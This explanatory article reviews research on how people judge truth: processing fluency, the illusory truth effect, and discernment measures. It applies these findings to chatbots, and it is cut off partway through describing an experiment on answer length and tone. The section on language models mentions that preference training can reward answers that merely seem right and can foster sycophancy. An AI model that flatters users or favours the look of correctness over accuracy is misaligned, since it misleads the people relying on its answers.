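# When plausibility replaces accuracy, and what it means for persuasive AI

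## How people judge whether a claim is true

People cannot check most of what they read. They judge a claim partly by its content and source, and partly by whether it feels easy to read, familiar or consistent with what they already think. Psychologists have studied these judgments since the 1970s, mostly with trivia, advertising and news. The research now also applies to chatbots, which can give a wrong answer in the same clear and confident prose as a right one.

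In July 2026 a Florida man sued OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (CBS News, 2026) reports his allegation that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a nearly fatal pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. If this allegation, which is unproven, is right, the advice was plausible, meaning that it seemed likely to him before any checking. But it was not accurate, because it did not match the best available evidence, which is the test of accuracy however anyone feels about a claim. He believed the advice, in that he took it as true and acted on it. If he would otherwise have gone to a doctor, it also persuaded him, because it changed his mind. If he had already decided that the symptoms were harmless, it left in place a false belief he already held.

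False claims can seem plausible, and true ones implausible. Many people find it plausible that a camel stores water in its hump (it stores fat) and implausible that an octopus has three hearts (it does). Both examples come from *Judging Truth*, a review by the psychologists Brashier and Marsh of how people decide what to believe. The review covers only claims that have a right answer and leaves out research on persuasion, because much of that research concerns attitudes. A person can accept that Barack Obama was the first black president of the United States without liking or disliking him. So a message can persuade people without making their beliefs more or less accurate, and findings about attitudes may not apply to beliefs about facts.

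### What a reader has to go on

According to Schwarz (2023), people judge a claim by whether it is compatible with other things they know, whether it is internally consistent and plausible, whether evidence supports it, whether other people accept it, and whether its source is credible. They can assess each of these slowly, by recalling and weighing relevant details, or quickly, by noticing how easy the claim is to process.

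Someone who reads that a pain in the calf after a long flight is a pulled muscle would have to ask what else causes such pain, and how a doctor would tell the causes apart, to weigh the evidence. It is quicker to notice that the explanation is simple and that pulled muscles come readily to mind. The same shortcut works for judging what others think, since an explanation that sounds familiar is presumably what people say. Schwarz points out that ease favours acceptance on all five criteria. It can therefore stand in for any of the others, and a reader who relies on it may feel that they have considered the evidence.

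Readers can use stored knowledge or their memory of the source to settle whether a claim is true, but both require more of them. To use knowledge, they must have the relevant fact, recall it and compare it with the claim. To use the source, they must remember who made the claim and have some idea of how reliable that person is. Brashier and Marsh conclude that people often forget such information or fail to use it.

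People tend to believe a claim before they have evaluated it. Someone who knows nothing about Ghanaian law and hears that divorcing couples there must wear their wedding clothes to court is more likely to believe this than to reject it, although it is made up. This tendency is a sensible prior (the probability a person gives a claim before seeing new evidence), because most statements people meet in daily life are true and mundane.

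Processing fluency is the subjective experience of ease with which a person processes a stimulus, as Reber and Unkelbach (2010) define it in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*. For a claim, this means how easy it feels to read, understand or recall. Some causes of this feeling bear on truth. A coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one, as Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) note in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, and coherence is a fair reason to think better of a claim. But a claim is also easier to process when the text contrasts more sharply with its background, or when the reader has seen the claim before. People are more sensitive to the feeling than to its source, which is the usual explanation of the illusory truth effect, the tendency to rate repeated statements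 as truer than new ones.

### Why ease is often a reasonable guide

Relying on ease can be reasonable. Argentina has one capital, Buenos Aires, but there are many false statements that name another city, such as La Paz, Lima or Montevideo. Someone who reads about Argentina will meet the true statement more often than any particular false one, so the statement that comes easily is usually right.

Reber and Unkelbach turn this into an argument about justification. They take the view that a belief-forming habit is justified if it produces true beliefs more often than chance would, and they use Bayes' theorem to ask when ease passes that test:

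$$p(\text{true}\mid\text{easy}) = \frac{p(\text{easy}\mid\text{true})\,p(\text{true})}{p(\text{easy}\mid\text{true})\,p(\text{true}) + p(\text{easy}\mid\text{false})\,p(\text{false})}$$

The left side is the probability that a statement is true, given that it feels easy. They consider only statements the person has met before and assume that exposure makes true and false ones feel equally easy. The two "easy" terms on the right then cancel, leaving $p(\text{true})$, the share of true statements among those the person has met. If that share is above one half, judging easy statements to be true is more accurate than guessing.

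The benefit can be small. Suppose that 90 of 100 familiar statements are true and that a person accepts 60% of them, without otherwise telling true from false. They will rightly accept 54 and rightly reject 4, for a score of 58%. The argument also depends heavily on which statements are counted. A reviewer of the paper applied it to all possible statements, assuming that one in a thousand is true, that a third of the true ones feel easy, and that one in a thousand of the false ones does. An easy statement then has about one chance in four of being true, which is some 250 times the initial probability but still means the statement is probably false. Reber and Unkelbach reply that a person only has to judge the statements they encounter. That seems right, but the argument then depends on how many of those are true, which they acknowledge nobody has measured directly. They argue that the share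 is high because speakers usually say what they think is true, and because the truth has many false alternatives, each of them rare.

That second reason fails when a falsehood has become widespread. For example, a reader may well have heard that a camel's hump stores water more often than that it stores fat. Readers can also learn to distrust answers that come easily in a particular setting, as people who read many murder mysteries learn that the obvious suspect is usually innocent.

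### Discernment and response bias

To test how well someone judges claims, a researcher has to show them both true and false ones, because a person who rejects every false claim may be rejecting everything. Discernment is how much more often a person accepts true claims than false ones. *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) recommends it as the main outcome for studies of misinformation, usually calculated as the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones. Response bias is a general tendency to call claims true, or to call them false, regardless of their accuracy.

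Consider a reader who starts using a new source of information and becomes more accepting of everything.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 60% | 70% |
| False claims accepted | 40% | 50% |
| Gap | 20 points | 20 points |
| d′ | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| c (higher means stricter) | 0 | −0.26 |

The gap has not changed, so discernment is the same by the simple measure. But the reader now believes 50 out of 100 false claims, up from 40. Guay and colleagues therefore advise researchers to look at true and false items separately after computing the difference.

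Whether becoming more trusting makes a reader less accurate depends on how many of the claims they meet are true. If half the claims are true, the reader judges 60% correctly both before and after the change. If 90 in 100 are true, correct judgments rise from 60 to 68. If 90 in 100 are false, they fall from 60 to 52.

The last two rows of the table come from signal detection theory, a framework for decisions on uncertain evidence. It treats each claim as producing some strength of apparent truth in the reader's mind. True claims produce more of it on average, but the two groups overlap, and in the simplest version each follows a bell curve of the same width. The reader sets a cut-off and accepts whatever lies above it. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations, and c is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between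 them. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, apply both to true and false claims, with these formulas:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here $H$ is the share of true claims the reader accepts, $F$ is the share of false claims the reader accepts, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve. Before the change, $z(0.60)$ is 0.253 and $z(0.40)$ is −0.253, so d′ is about 0.51 and c is zero. Afterwards, $z(0.70)$ is 0.524 and $z(0.50)$ is zero, so d′ is about 0.52 and c is −0.26. The reader tells true claims from false ones about as well as before but accepts both more readily.

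In this example d′ and the plain gap lead to the same conclusion, but they diverge when acceptance rates approach 0 or 100%. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) compares two imaginary people who try to recognise faces they have seen. One says "old" to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones, the other to 98% and 50%. Both have a d′ of about 2, and they differ in how readily they say "old". The plain gap makes the first person's memory look better, at 68 points against 48. Wixted argues more broadly that no measure is neutral, and that anyone who reports a plain gap has adopted a theory of how people decide, usually without noticing.

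Ratings on a scale depend on how people use the numbers as well as on what they believe. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, give the example of Higham's move from Canada, where an average student essay earns about 70%, to Britain, where 70% is a first-class mark. He lowered his marks without thinking any less of the essays. Readers who rate headlines from 1 to 7 can likewise change their ratings without changing their view of the headlines. In the paper's calculations, the true and false items stay exactly one standard deviation apart, but the difference in average ratings is 0.997 if readers spread their answers over the scale and 2.180 if they mostly answer 1 or 7. Researchers who reported only this difference could conclude that discernment had doubled when readers had only started giving more extreme answers.

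Readers of such studies need the two acceptance rates as well as d′. The measure assumes two equally wide bell curves, which real data often violate, and it barely reflects the ten extra falsehoods in the example.

### Where language models come in

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing by having it predict each next word from the words before it and adjusting its internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. The model picks up facts because they help to predict text, and it picks up common errors for the same reason. Post-training then shapes how it answers. Developers have it imitate good example answers and reward it for solving problems with checkable results, as in mathematics or programming. Much of post-training is also preference training, in which people compare answers and mark the ones they prefer.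 A second model learns to imitate their ratings, and developers adjust the language model towards answers that the second model rates highly. A rater who does not check an answer can only judge how good it seems, so preference training can reward answers for seeming right. It can also encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when the evidence does not warrant it.

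Writing an orderly explanation with the right technical terms and no slips used to take time, and usually some acquaintance with the subject. Plenty of people still wrote polished nonsense, but the effort put off some of those who did not know what they were talking about, so polish was weak evidence of care. A language model produces polished answers in seconds, whether they are right or wrong. In Reber and Unkelbach's formula, ease of reading then becomes about equally likely for true and false answers, and the reader has only the base rate to go on, which is how often the model is right about questions of that kind. If it is right 95 times in 100, a reader who believes every answer will do well on the whole, but ease of reading will not help them find the five wrong answers.

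## Repeated claims and the illusory truth effect

Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino first measured the illusory truth effect in 1977. They gave college students three lists of 60 plausible statements, two weeks apart, and asked them to rate how true each statement was on a seven-point scale. Some statements were true, like the claim that lithium is the lightest metal, and others were false, like the claim that the capybara is the largest marsupial (it is a rodent). Twenty statements appeared on all three lists. Their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.6, then 4.7, while ratings of the statements that appeared only once stayed level. The rise was no smaller for false statements than for true ones, as Hassan and Barber (2021) note in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*.

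Most later experiments are shorter. Participants first see a list of statements, often while doing an unrelated task such as rating how interesting each one is. After a delay, they rate the truth of a second list, which mixes statements from the first list with new ones. The size of the effect is the average truth rating of the old statements minus that of the new ones. Researchers usually make each statement old for half of the participants and new for the other half, so the difference cannot come from the statements themselves.

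The delay is often short. Lesche and Stump (2026), in *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, pooled raw data from 59 such studies with 12,249 participants. The delay averaged four minutes when both parts took place on the same day and about a week when they didn't. The statements are mostly trivia that few people know, such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy. Participants therefore have little to judge by except how a statement feels, so the standard experiment probably tests repetition under conditions that favour an effect.

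### How large the effect is

The most complete summary comes from Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. They combined 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants, published between 1977 and 2025, and arrived at an average effect of g = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. The measure g is the difference between two averages, counted in standard deviations:

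$$g = J \cdot \frac{M_{\text{repeated}} - M_{\text{new}}}{s}$$

Here $M$ is an average truth rating, $s$ is the standard deviation of the ratings, and $J$ is a factor slightly below one that corrects for small samples. If ratings of old and new statements follow bell curves of equal width, a g of 0.37 means that a randomly chosen old statement gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

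The value of 0.37 already includes a correction for small-study effects. Small studies give imprecise results, which should scatter evenly around the true effect. In this literature they mostly fall on the high side, and small studies with weak or negative results are scarce, probably because many of them never appeared in print. Ye and colleagues corrected for this with a method called PEESE, which fits a line through the effect sizes:

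$$g_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\mathrm{SE}_i^2 + \text{error}$$

$\mathrm{SE}_i$ is the standard error of a result, which is larger in smaller studies. The corrected estimate is the intercept $\beta_0$, the effect the line predicts for a study so large that its standard error is zero. An earlier meta-analysis of studies up to 2006, which made no such correction, estimated an effect of 0.53 for the same comparison.

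The corrected figure still depends on guesses about data missing from old papers. Ye and colleagues had to fill in standard deviations for 136 of the 366 effects using other studies. They also had to fill in 282 correlations between the ratings of old and new statements. Depending on the values they chose, the average ranged from 0.35 to 0.44. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, had found the same gaps and concluded that a valid meta-analysis of the whole literature was impossible. They pointed out that studies that report standard deviations may be more careful than those that don't, in which case borrowing their figures would inflate the average.

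Lesche and Stump's database avoids this problem because it holds the original ratings, although only from researchers who shared their data. Repetition raised ratings by about 8% of the scale, or somewhat less than half a point on a 1-to-6 scale. For studies that asked for a "true" or "false" answer, their model implies that a typical person accepts a typical new statement 51% of the time and a typical repeated one 66% of the time. Two quite different methods therefore show a modest effect.

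The effect varies widely around this average. Ye and colleagues attribute about 55% of the variance in their effect sizes to differences between studies, 30% to differences between results within a study, and the remaining 15% or so to chance. Their estimates imply that true effects have a mean of 0.37 and a standard deviation of roughly 0.45. If those effects follow a bell curve, repetition would do nothing or lower belief in about one setting in five. Some of the variation may be an artefact of dividing by standard deviations that differ between studies. The PEESE correction is also less reliable when results vary this much.

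In Lesche and Stump's analysis of rating scales, the repetition effect averaged 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across people, 0.07 across experiments and 0.03 across statements. The effect therefore seems to depend more on who is reading than on which piece of trivia they read.

Ye and colleagues also assessed each study for risk of bias, meaning features of its design or reporting that could distort the result. They rated 43 of the 182 studies as low risk and had some concerns about the other 139, mainly because the researchers had not registered their plans in advance and could have chosen which results to report. The effects did not differ significantly between the two groups. Ye and colleagues did not register their review in advance either. Nearly all the articles came from Europe and North America, so it is unclear how far the result holds elsewhere.

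### What makes the effect larger or smaller

Ye and colleagues compared studies done under different conditions. These are the main results:

| Condition | g | 95% interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard statements, mostly trivia | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 43 |
| Passive reading or listening at first exposure | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |
| Unrelated task at first exposure | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 213 |
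| Judging truth at first exposure | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
| No veracity cue | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 | 287 |
| Cue that the statement is true | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 | 33 |
| Cue that the statement is false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 | 40 |
| Warning before first exposure | 0.34 | 0.25 to 0.43 | 163 |
| No warning before first exposure | 0.44 | 0.32 to 0.57 | 41 |

Ye and colleagues did not adjust these subgroup figures for the other conditions. Studies of headlines may have used different tasks or delays from studies of trivia, which could explain some or all of the gap between 0.41 and 0.17. A separate regression that holds the other conditions constant still shows a significantly smaller effect for headlines than for standard statements. It also confirms that the effect is smaller when people judge truth early or receive cues that a statement is false.

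Headlines are the most relevant material for misinformation, and repetition increases belief in them less than half as much, on average, as it does for trivia. Ye and colleagues suggest that researchers seldom choose headlines for their ambiguity, and that the look of a social media post may make readers more cautious. Applying the trivia average to news will probably overstate how much repetition increases belief.

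A veracity cue is any sign given with a claim about whether it is true, including remarks on the reliability of its source. When people received a cue of falsity at first exposure, they later rated the repeated statements as less true than new ones. The size of the effect seems to depend on the kind of cue. Telling participants at the end of the first phase which statements were false gave a g of −1.12, and hedges such as "it is unlikely that" gave −0.57. Labels, such as a note that fact-checkers dispute the claim, gave an effect near zero (0.04). Each of these figures rests on seven effect sizes or fewer, so the ranking is tentative. Still, the overall result is reassuring for anyone who has to repeat a myth to correct it.

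General warnings that some statements may be false made no clear difference to the illusory truth effect, whether they came before the first exposure or before the rating. This is weak evidence that warnings fail, because many papers do not report what participants were told. Ye and colleagues could not tell whether participants were warned before exposure for 162 of the 366 effects, or before the rating for 259. At least one experiment found that a warning before exposure reduced the effect.

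The effect of repetition also did not differ significantly between true statements (g = 0.46) and false ones (g = 0.33). So repetition mostly changes response bias and leaves discernment roughly unchanged. Whether it makes readers more or less accurate depends on what share of the repeated statements are true.

The most promising remedy is to judge a claim's accuracy when first encountering it. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, tested this with 60 claims about products from invented brands. In one experiment, 527 people read the claims and later rated repeated claims as truer than new ones. In the other, another 519 people rated the truth of each claim as they first saw it. They later rated repeated and new claims as about equally true, although the sample was large enough to detect a small difference.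 Because these were separate experiments, participants were not randomly assigned to read or judge the claims, but the pattern agrees with earlier work and with the meta-analysis.

Bell and colleagues favour the explanation that people who judge a claim store a "true" or "false" tag with it and sometimes recall the tag later. That would also explain why the protection wears off. In earlier research they cite, the illusory truth effect returned after a week, presumably because people had forgotten their first judgement. The protection may also require some knowledge of the subject. Hassan and Barber describe a study in which acting as a fact-checker helped participants, at least when they knew enough to check the statement.

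When people first read a claim, noticing what kind of claim it is seems to be enough to change how true it feels later, even if they don't judge its truth at the time. Riesthuis and Woods (2023), in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, ran three experiments with 552 people. When participants first sorted statements by topic, repetition raised the truth ratings of facts, falsehoods and opinions. When they instead first classified each statement as a fact or an opinion, repetition no longer raised the ratings of opinions.

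### Why repetition has this effect

According to the fluency theory, repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. In support of this, people also rate unrepeated statements as truer when they are in a more legible font. The effect can also reverse, with people starting to rate repeated statements as less true, if an experiment teaches them that statements that are easy to process tend to be false.

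The psychologists Christian Unkelbach and Sarah Rom proposed the referential theory, which attributes the effect to links in memory between the concepts a statement refers to. Riesthuis and Woods illustrate it with the claim that the Pan-American Highway is the longest road in the world. Most readers already connect "Pan-American Highway" with "road" but have no link from either to "longest". Reading the sentence creates that link, and reading it again strengthens it. When readers next see the sentence, its parts fit together in memory, and readers take this coherence as a sign of truth.

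The two theories are compatible. Hassan and Barber argue that coherent ideas are easier to process, and that this ease raises belief. The referential theory also explains where the ease comes from when the wording changes. If only the look or sound of a sentence mattered, a paraphrase should raise belief much less than an exact repeat. Ye and colleagues found no such disadvantage. The effect was g = 0.63 for paraphrases (from 16 effect sizes) and 0.36 for exact repeats, and the difference was not significant once they allowed for other conditions. The referential theory also predicts that repeating the same words in a conflicting claim will not raise belief, because the links no longer agree. It explains less about the effect of fonts, which change how easily people read a sentence without changing what it refers to.

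This result does not decide between the theories, because understanding a claim once can also make a paraphrase of it easier to understand. Ye and colleagues warn that their comparisons are not direct tests of either theory. In practice, repetition can make a falsehood seem truer even when nobody repeats it word for word.

### How the effect grows with more repetitions

The meta-analysis leaves out studies in which people saw a statement several times before rating it. Hassan and Barber studied this case in two online experiments. Participants saw plausible but little-known trivia up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 in the other, all in a single session, and rated its truth a week later on a scale from 1 to 6.

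| Times seen a week earlier | Average rating, experiment 1 | Average rating, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, the first exposure added 0.62 points to the rating, the next eight together added 0.52, and the 18 after that added 0.09. In both experiments, a logarithmic curve, on which each repetition adds less than the one before, fitted the ratings better than a straight line. Because a logarithmic curve never stops rising, Hassan and Barber infer that belief may keep growing by ever smaller amounts. Their data are equally consistent with a plateau after about nine exposures, since none of the later differences was significant.

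The experiments were small, with final samples of 51 and 57 people after many others dropped out between sessions. All the statements were true, so applying the results to false ones relies on other studies, in which the effect of repetition didn't depend on whether a statement was true. Participants also had no reason to suspect anyone's motives. Hassan and Barber describe an earlier study in which a newspaper interview repeated a claim about microcredit up to seven times. Repetition made the claim more believable in one way, but readers also began to suspect that the speaker wanted to persuade them, trusted him less and rated the claim lower. Heavy repetition by someone with an obvious interest can therefore weaken its own effect.

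### When people know better

Lisa Fazio, Nadia Brashier and colleagues found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) that repeating false statements made them seem truer even to people who knew the correct answer. One such statement was that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots, which repetition made more believable even to people who could name the kilt when asked directly. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition only works when people do not know the answer.

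They compared two models of how this might happen. In one, a person first consults their knowledge and goes by ease only if they have none. In the other, ease can settle the matter before the person consults their knowledge. For a false statement, the chance that someone answers "true" is then

$$P_{\text{knowledge first}} = (1-k)\,[f + (1-f)\,u], \qquad P_{\text{ease first}} = f + (1-f)(1-k)\,u$$

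where $k$ is the chance that the person knows the statement is false, $f$ is the chance that they go by ease, and $u$ is the chance that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on. Suppose $k$ is 0.8, $u$ is 0.5, and repetition raises $f$ from 0 to 0.2. If knowledge comes first, acceptance rises from 10% to 12%. If ease comes first, it rises from 10% to 28%. According to Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, the model with ease first fitted the results of the 2015 study well and the other did not. People who have the right answer in memory apparently do not always look for it.

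Jiang and colleagues tested whether the effect extends to claims that conflict with a person's convictions. In the larger of their two experiments, 110 people who accept climate science read a set of claims and, 15 minutes later, rated those claims and some new ones on a scale from 1 to 6. Having seen a climate-sceptical claim once before raised its average rating from 3.18 to 3.78, from just below the midpoint to just above it. The average rating for claims in line with climate science rose from 3.70 to 4.56. Even the 36 participants who were most alarmed about climate change rated repeated sceptical claims higher than new ones, at 3.50 against 2.97.

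These participants still preferred the claims that matched their views, so repetition added to the influence of prior belief without replacing it. The study covers only four sceptical claims and a delay of 15 minutes. People can also reject climate scepticism without knowing that a particular claim is false, so the kilt example is a better test of knowledge.

Claims that nearly everyone recognises as absurd are harder to study. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019), in *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, argue that repetition increases the underlying sense of truth by the same amount for every claim, but that yes-or-no answers hide this at the extremes. Under the bell curves of signal detection theory, a shift of 0.37 standard deviations raises acceptance from 50% to 64% for a borderline claim, but only from 1% to 2.5% for one that almost everybody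 rejects. In their experiment, the effect was visible for moderately plausible statements but not for the most or least plausible ones.

Lacassagne and colleagues therefore used a finer scale, from −50 (definitely false) to +50 (definitely true), and showed 232 people absurd statements, such as that elephants run faster than cheetahs, five times each. The average rating rose from −43.6 to −41.2. About 53% of participants rated the repeated statements higher, 19% showed no difference, and 28% rated them lower. So repetition does make very implausible claims seem slightly truer on average, but hardly anyone comes to believe them. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, reanalysed two earlier data sets and found that the effect is usually larger for ambiguous statements, which makes repetition most dangerous for falsehoods that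 already sound reasonable.

### Repetition by language models

Language models pick up common errors in training and can repeat falsehoods of this kind several times within one chat. A model can state a claim, restate it in a closing summary and rely on it again when answering a follow-up question. It generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, so an early error becomes part of the text it continues. If the model adopts a falsehood that the user keeps repeating, it can also repeat that falsehood back to the user. Based on Hassan and Barber's figures, the first few repetitions would increase the user's belief most.

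Someone who asks the same question in a new chat a week later will often get the same claim in different words. The evidence on paraphrases suggests that the new wording offers little protection. The delay also offers little, since studies with a gap of more than a week still show an effect of 0.25. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that exposures raise belief more when they are spread out than when they come all at once.

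Different chatbots may also repeat the same misconception, because developers train their models on much of the same public text. A user who checks one chatbot against another may then take their agreement as confirmation. Suppose two chatbots each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so an answer they agree on is correct in 94% of cases. If they make exactly the same errors, they always agree, but the shared answer is correct only 80% of the time, so the second chatbot makes the claim more familiar without adding any evidence.

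Few experiments have directly tested whether AI-written repetition changes people's beliefs in this way, and the most relevant one used social media posts. Dash and colleagues took messages from two American disinformation campaigns, one claiming that the 2020 presidential election was stolen and the other that an elite had used the Covid-19 pandemic for profit. They had ChatGPT paraphrase the messages and showed 1,200 people the paraphrases, identical copies or unrelated posts. Seven of the ten posts in a set carried the campaign's message.

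Neither form of repetition significantly raised belief across all participants. Belief in the exact claim in the AI-written posts rose by an estimated 0.13 points on a six-point scale, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.29. That interval excludes a rise as large as the 0.6 points in the climate study. The paraphrased posts led participants to think that more people accepted the campaign's story, while the identical copies had no significant effect on this perception. But the difference between paraphrases and copies was not significant either, so the experiment does not show that rewording by AI makes repetition more persuasive. In an unplanned analysis, Dash and colleagues found weak evidence (p = 0.046) that paraphrases raised belief in the exact claim more among Republicans than among Democrats.

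The design may have hidden an effect. Most participants already rejected the claims, which were famous and politically charged. The standard experiment has participants rate old and new claims side by side, but this one did not. Ease of processing seems to influence judgment mainly when some statements feel easier to process than others. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now old, though paraphrasing a short post is a simple task.

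Conversations with chatbots may work differently from posts. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), a chatbot that interviewed people as witnesses misled 36.4% of them about what they had seen, while a survey misled 21.6%. The two formats differ in many ways, so the difference in results cannot be attributed to repetition. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) tests repetition on readers simulated by language models, which is no substitute for testing people. People who ask a chatbot a question may also weigh the answer more carefully than people who read trivia for an experiment, and judging a claim at first sight weakens the illusory truth effect. A direct test would have people ask a chatbot real questions on several days, vary how often a false claim comes up, and later ask them to rate it among claims they have not seen.

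## Fluent wording, length and confident tone

A claim can feel easy to take in the first time someone reads it because the print is clear, the wording is simple or the sentence rhymes. This kind of ease matters for chatbots because users often see a claim only once, in the chatbot's answer.

### Ease without repetition

In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people true and false statements in print that was either easy or hard to read against its background. Antes, Schwan and Huff (2025) report in *Processing of veracity cues* that participants judged the hard-to-read statements true no more often than chance, but judged the clear ones true more often than chance, whether or not they were true. Clear print therefore changed response bias, making people more likely to call a statement true, but did not change discernment, their ability to tell true statements from false ones.

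Christian Unkelbach later repeated the experiment with the same result, which makes the finding fairly solid. He also reversed the effect by giving people practice items in which the clear statements tended to be false, much as training can reverse the effect of repetition. The finding has little bearing on chat windows themselves, because they show right and wrong answers in the same type.

The evidence on rhyme is weaker. In 2000 Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh asked people how accurately some unfamiliar sayings describe human behaviour. People thought "woes unite foes" more accurate than "woes unite enemies", although the two mean the same. The difference shrank when the researchers told participants to separate what a saying meant from how it sounded. There is no right answer to how accurate such sayings are, so the study cannot show that rhyme makes anyone less accurate about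 facts. Changing the last word also changes the rhythm, so rhyme may not explain the whole difference.

Even if people are more likely to believe text that is easy to read, making a chatbot's answers harder to read seems unlikely to make them more cautious. In an early experiment, people who read trick questions in a faint font were more likely to reject the tempting wrong answer. But in 2015 Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues pooled data from that experiment and 16 attempts to repeat it, and found no benefit.

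Jochim Hansen, Alice Dechêne and Michaela Wänke reported in 2008 that an easy-to-read statement seemed truer when it came after hard-to-read ones, which fits the view that ease matters mainly by comparison. A chatbot's answers are nearly all equally polished, so polish may do little to make one seem truer than another. It could still make them seem truer than a rambling forum post or a dense medical leaflet, but none of the experiments below makes that comparison.

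### Telling fluent truths from fluent falsehoods

Chatbot answers differ in how easy they are to read, how long they are, how sure they sound and whether they cite sources. Two recent experiments tested how well readers judge answers when the false ones closely resemble the true ones in these respects.

For *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prepared six short academic summaries, some true and some false, about silk, matcha and quantum computing. The false ones matched the true ones in length and tone but contained made-up details, such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China. Each of 81 people rated three summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). When the summaries carried no label or other signal, the false ones averaged 6.28 and the true ones 5.78, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.43).

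Zhang and colleagues conclude that readers fell into a "fluency trap", but nobody in the experiment read a clumsy version, so the result cannot show that people believed the false summaries because they were fluent. The topics also differed. Without a signal, every true summary was about quantum computing and every false one was about silk or matcha, and people may be warier of claims about physics than about tea. Only about 27 people rated the true summary in this condition, so even a sizeable difference could have gone undetected.

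A much larger experiment, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), gives a firmer estimate. Each of 5,151 American adults who regularly used AI saw a screenshot of one question and a chatbot's answer. The error in the wrong answers was either advice to water a snake plant every day, a calculation that multiplied a force by a mass instead of dividing, or a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug that was five times too high. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.776 and of incorrect ones at 3.628.

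With so many participants, this difference is clearly not due to chance, but it is only 0.16 standard deviations. If the ratings follow bell curves, a random reader of a correct answer would give a higher rating than a random reader of an incorrect answer about 55% of the time. Participants had only a screenshot to judge from and had nothing at stake, so people asking about their own plant or prescription might be better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

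### Length and tone of certainty

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared a model's confidence in its answers with users' confidence in those answers. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen letter, from A to D, when predicting the next word. For short trivia answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Chatbots do not normally show users these probabilities.

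In the two main experiments, 301 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and, in most cases, an explanation. They estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, all of them now old. Steyvers and colleagues scored the estimates in two ways. The first is the expected calibration error, which measures how far confidence lies from the share of answers that are right:

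$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

They sorted the $N$ estimates into bands $B_m$ (such as 80% to 90%) and compared the average estimate in each band with the share of those answers that were right. If the estimates in a band average 90% and 60% of the answers are right, that band has an error of 0.30. The second score, the AUC, measures discernment as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

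With the models' ordinary explanations, users' AUC was between 0.589 and 0.602, while the models' own confidence scored between 0.746 and 0.781 on the same questions. The models' confidence therefore contained usable information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it reached users. Users also overestimated accuracy, especially on the multiple-choice questions, but the size of this error depends on the choice of questions. The researchers included many hard questions to get an even spread of model confidence. GPT-4o mini was right on 63% of the questions that participants saw, against 85% of the larger set they came from, so someone who assumed its usual accuracy would look overconfident. The choice of hard questions does not explain the low AUC, which depends only on how people rank the answers.

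The second experiment varied tone and length. Each explanation began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", or a close variant. The median length was between 64 and 115 words for long explanations, depending on the model, and between 24 and 34 for short ones. A third kind, of about 9 words, gave only the answer and the statement of certainty.

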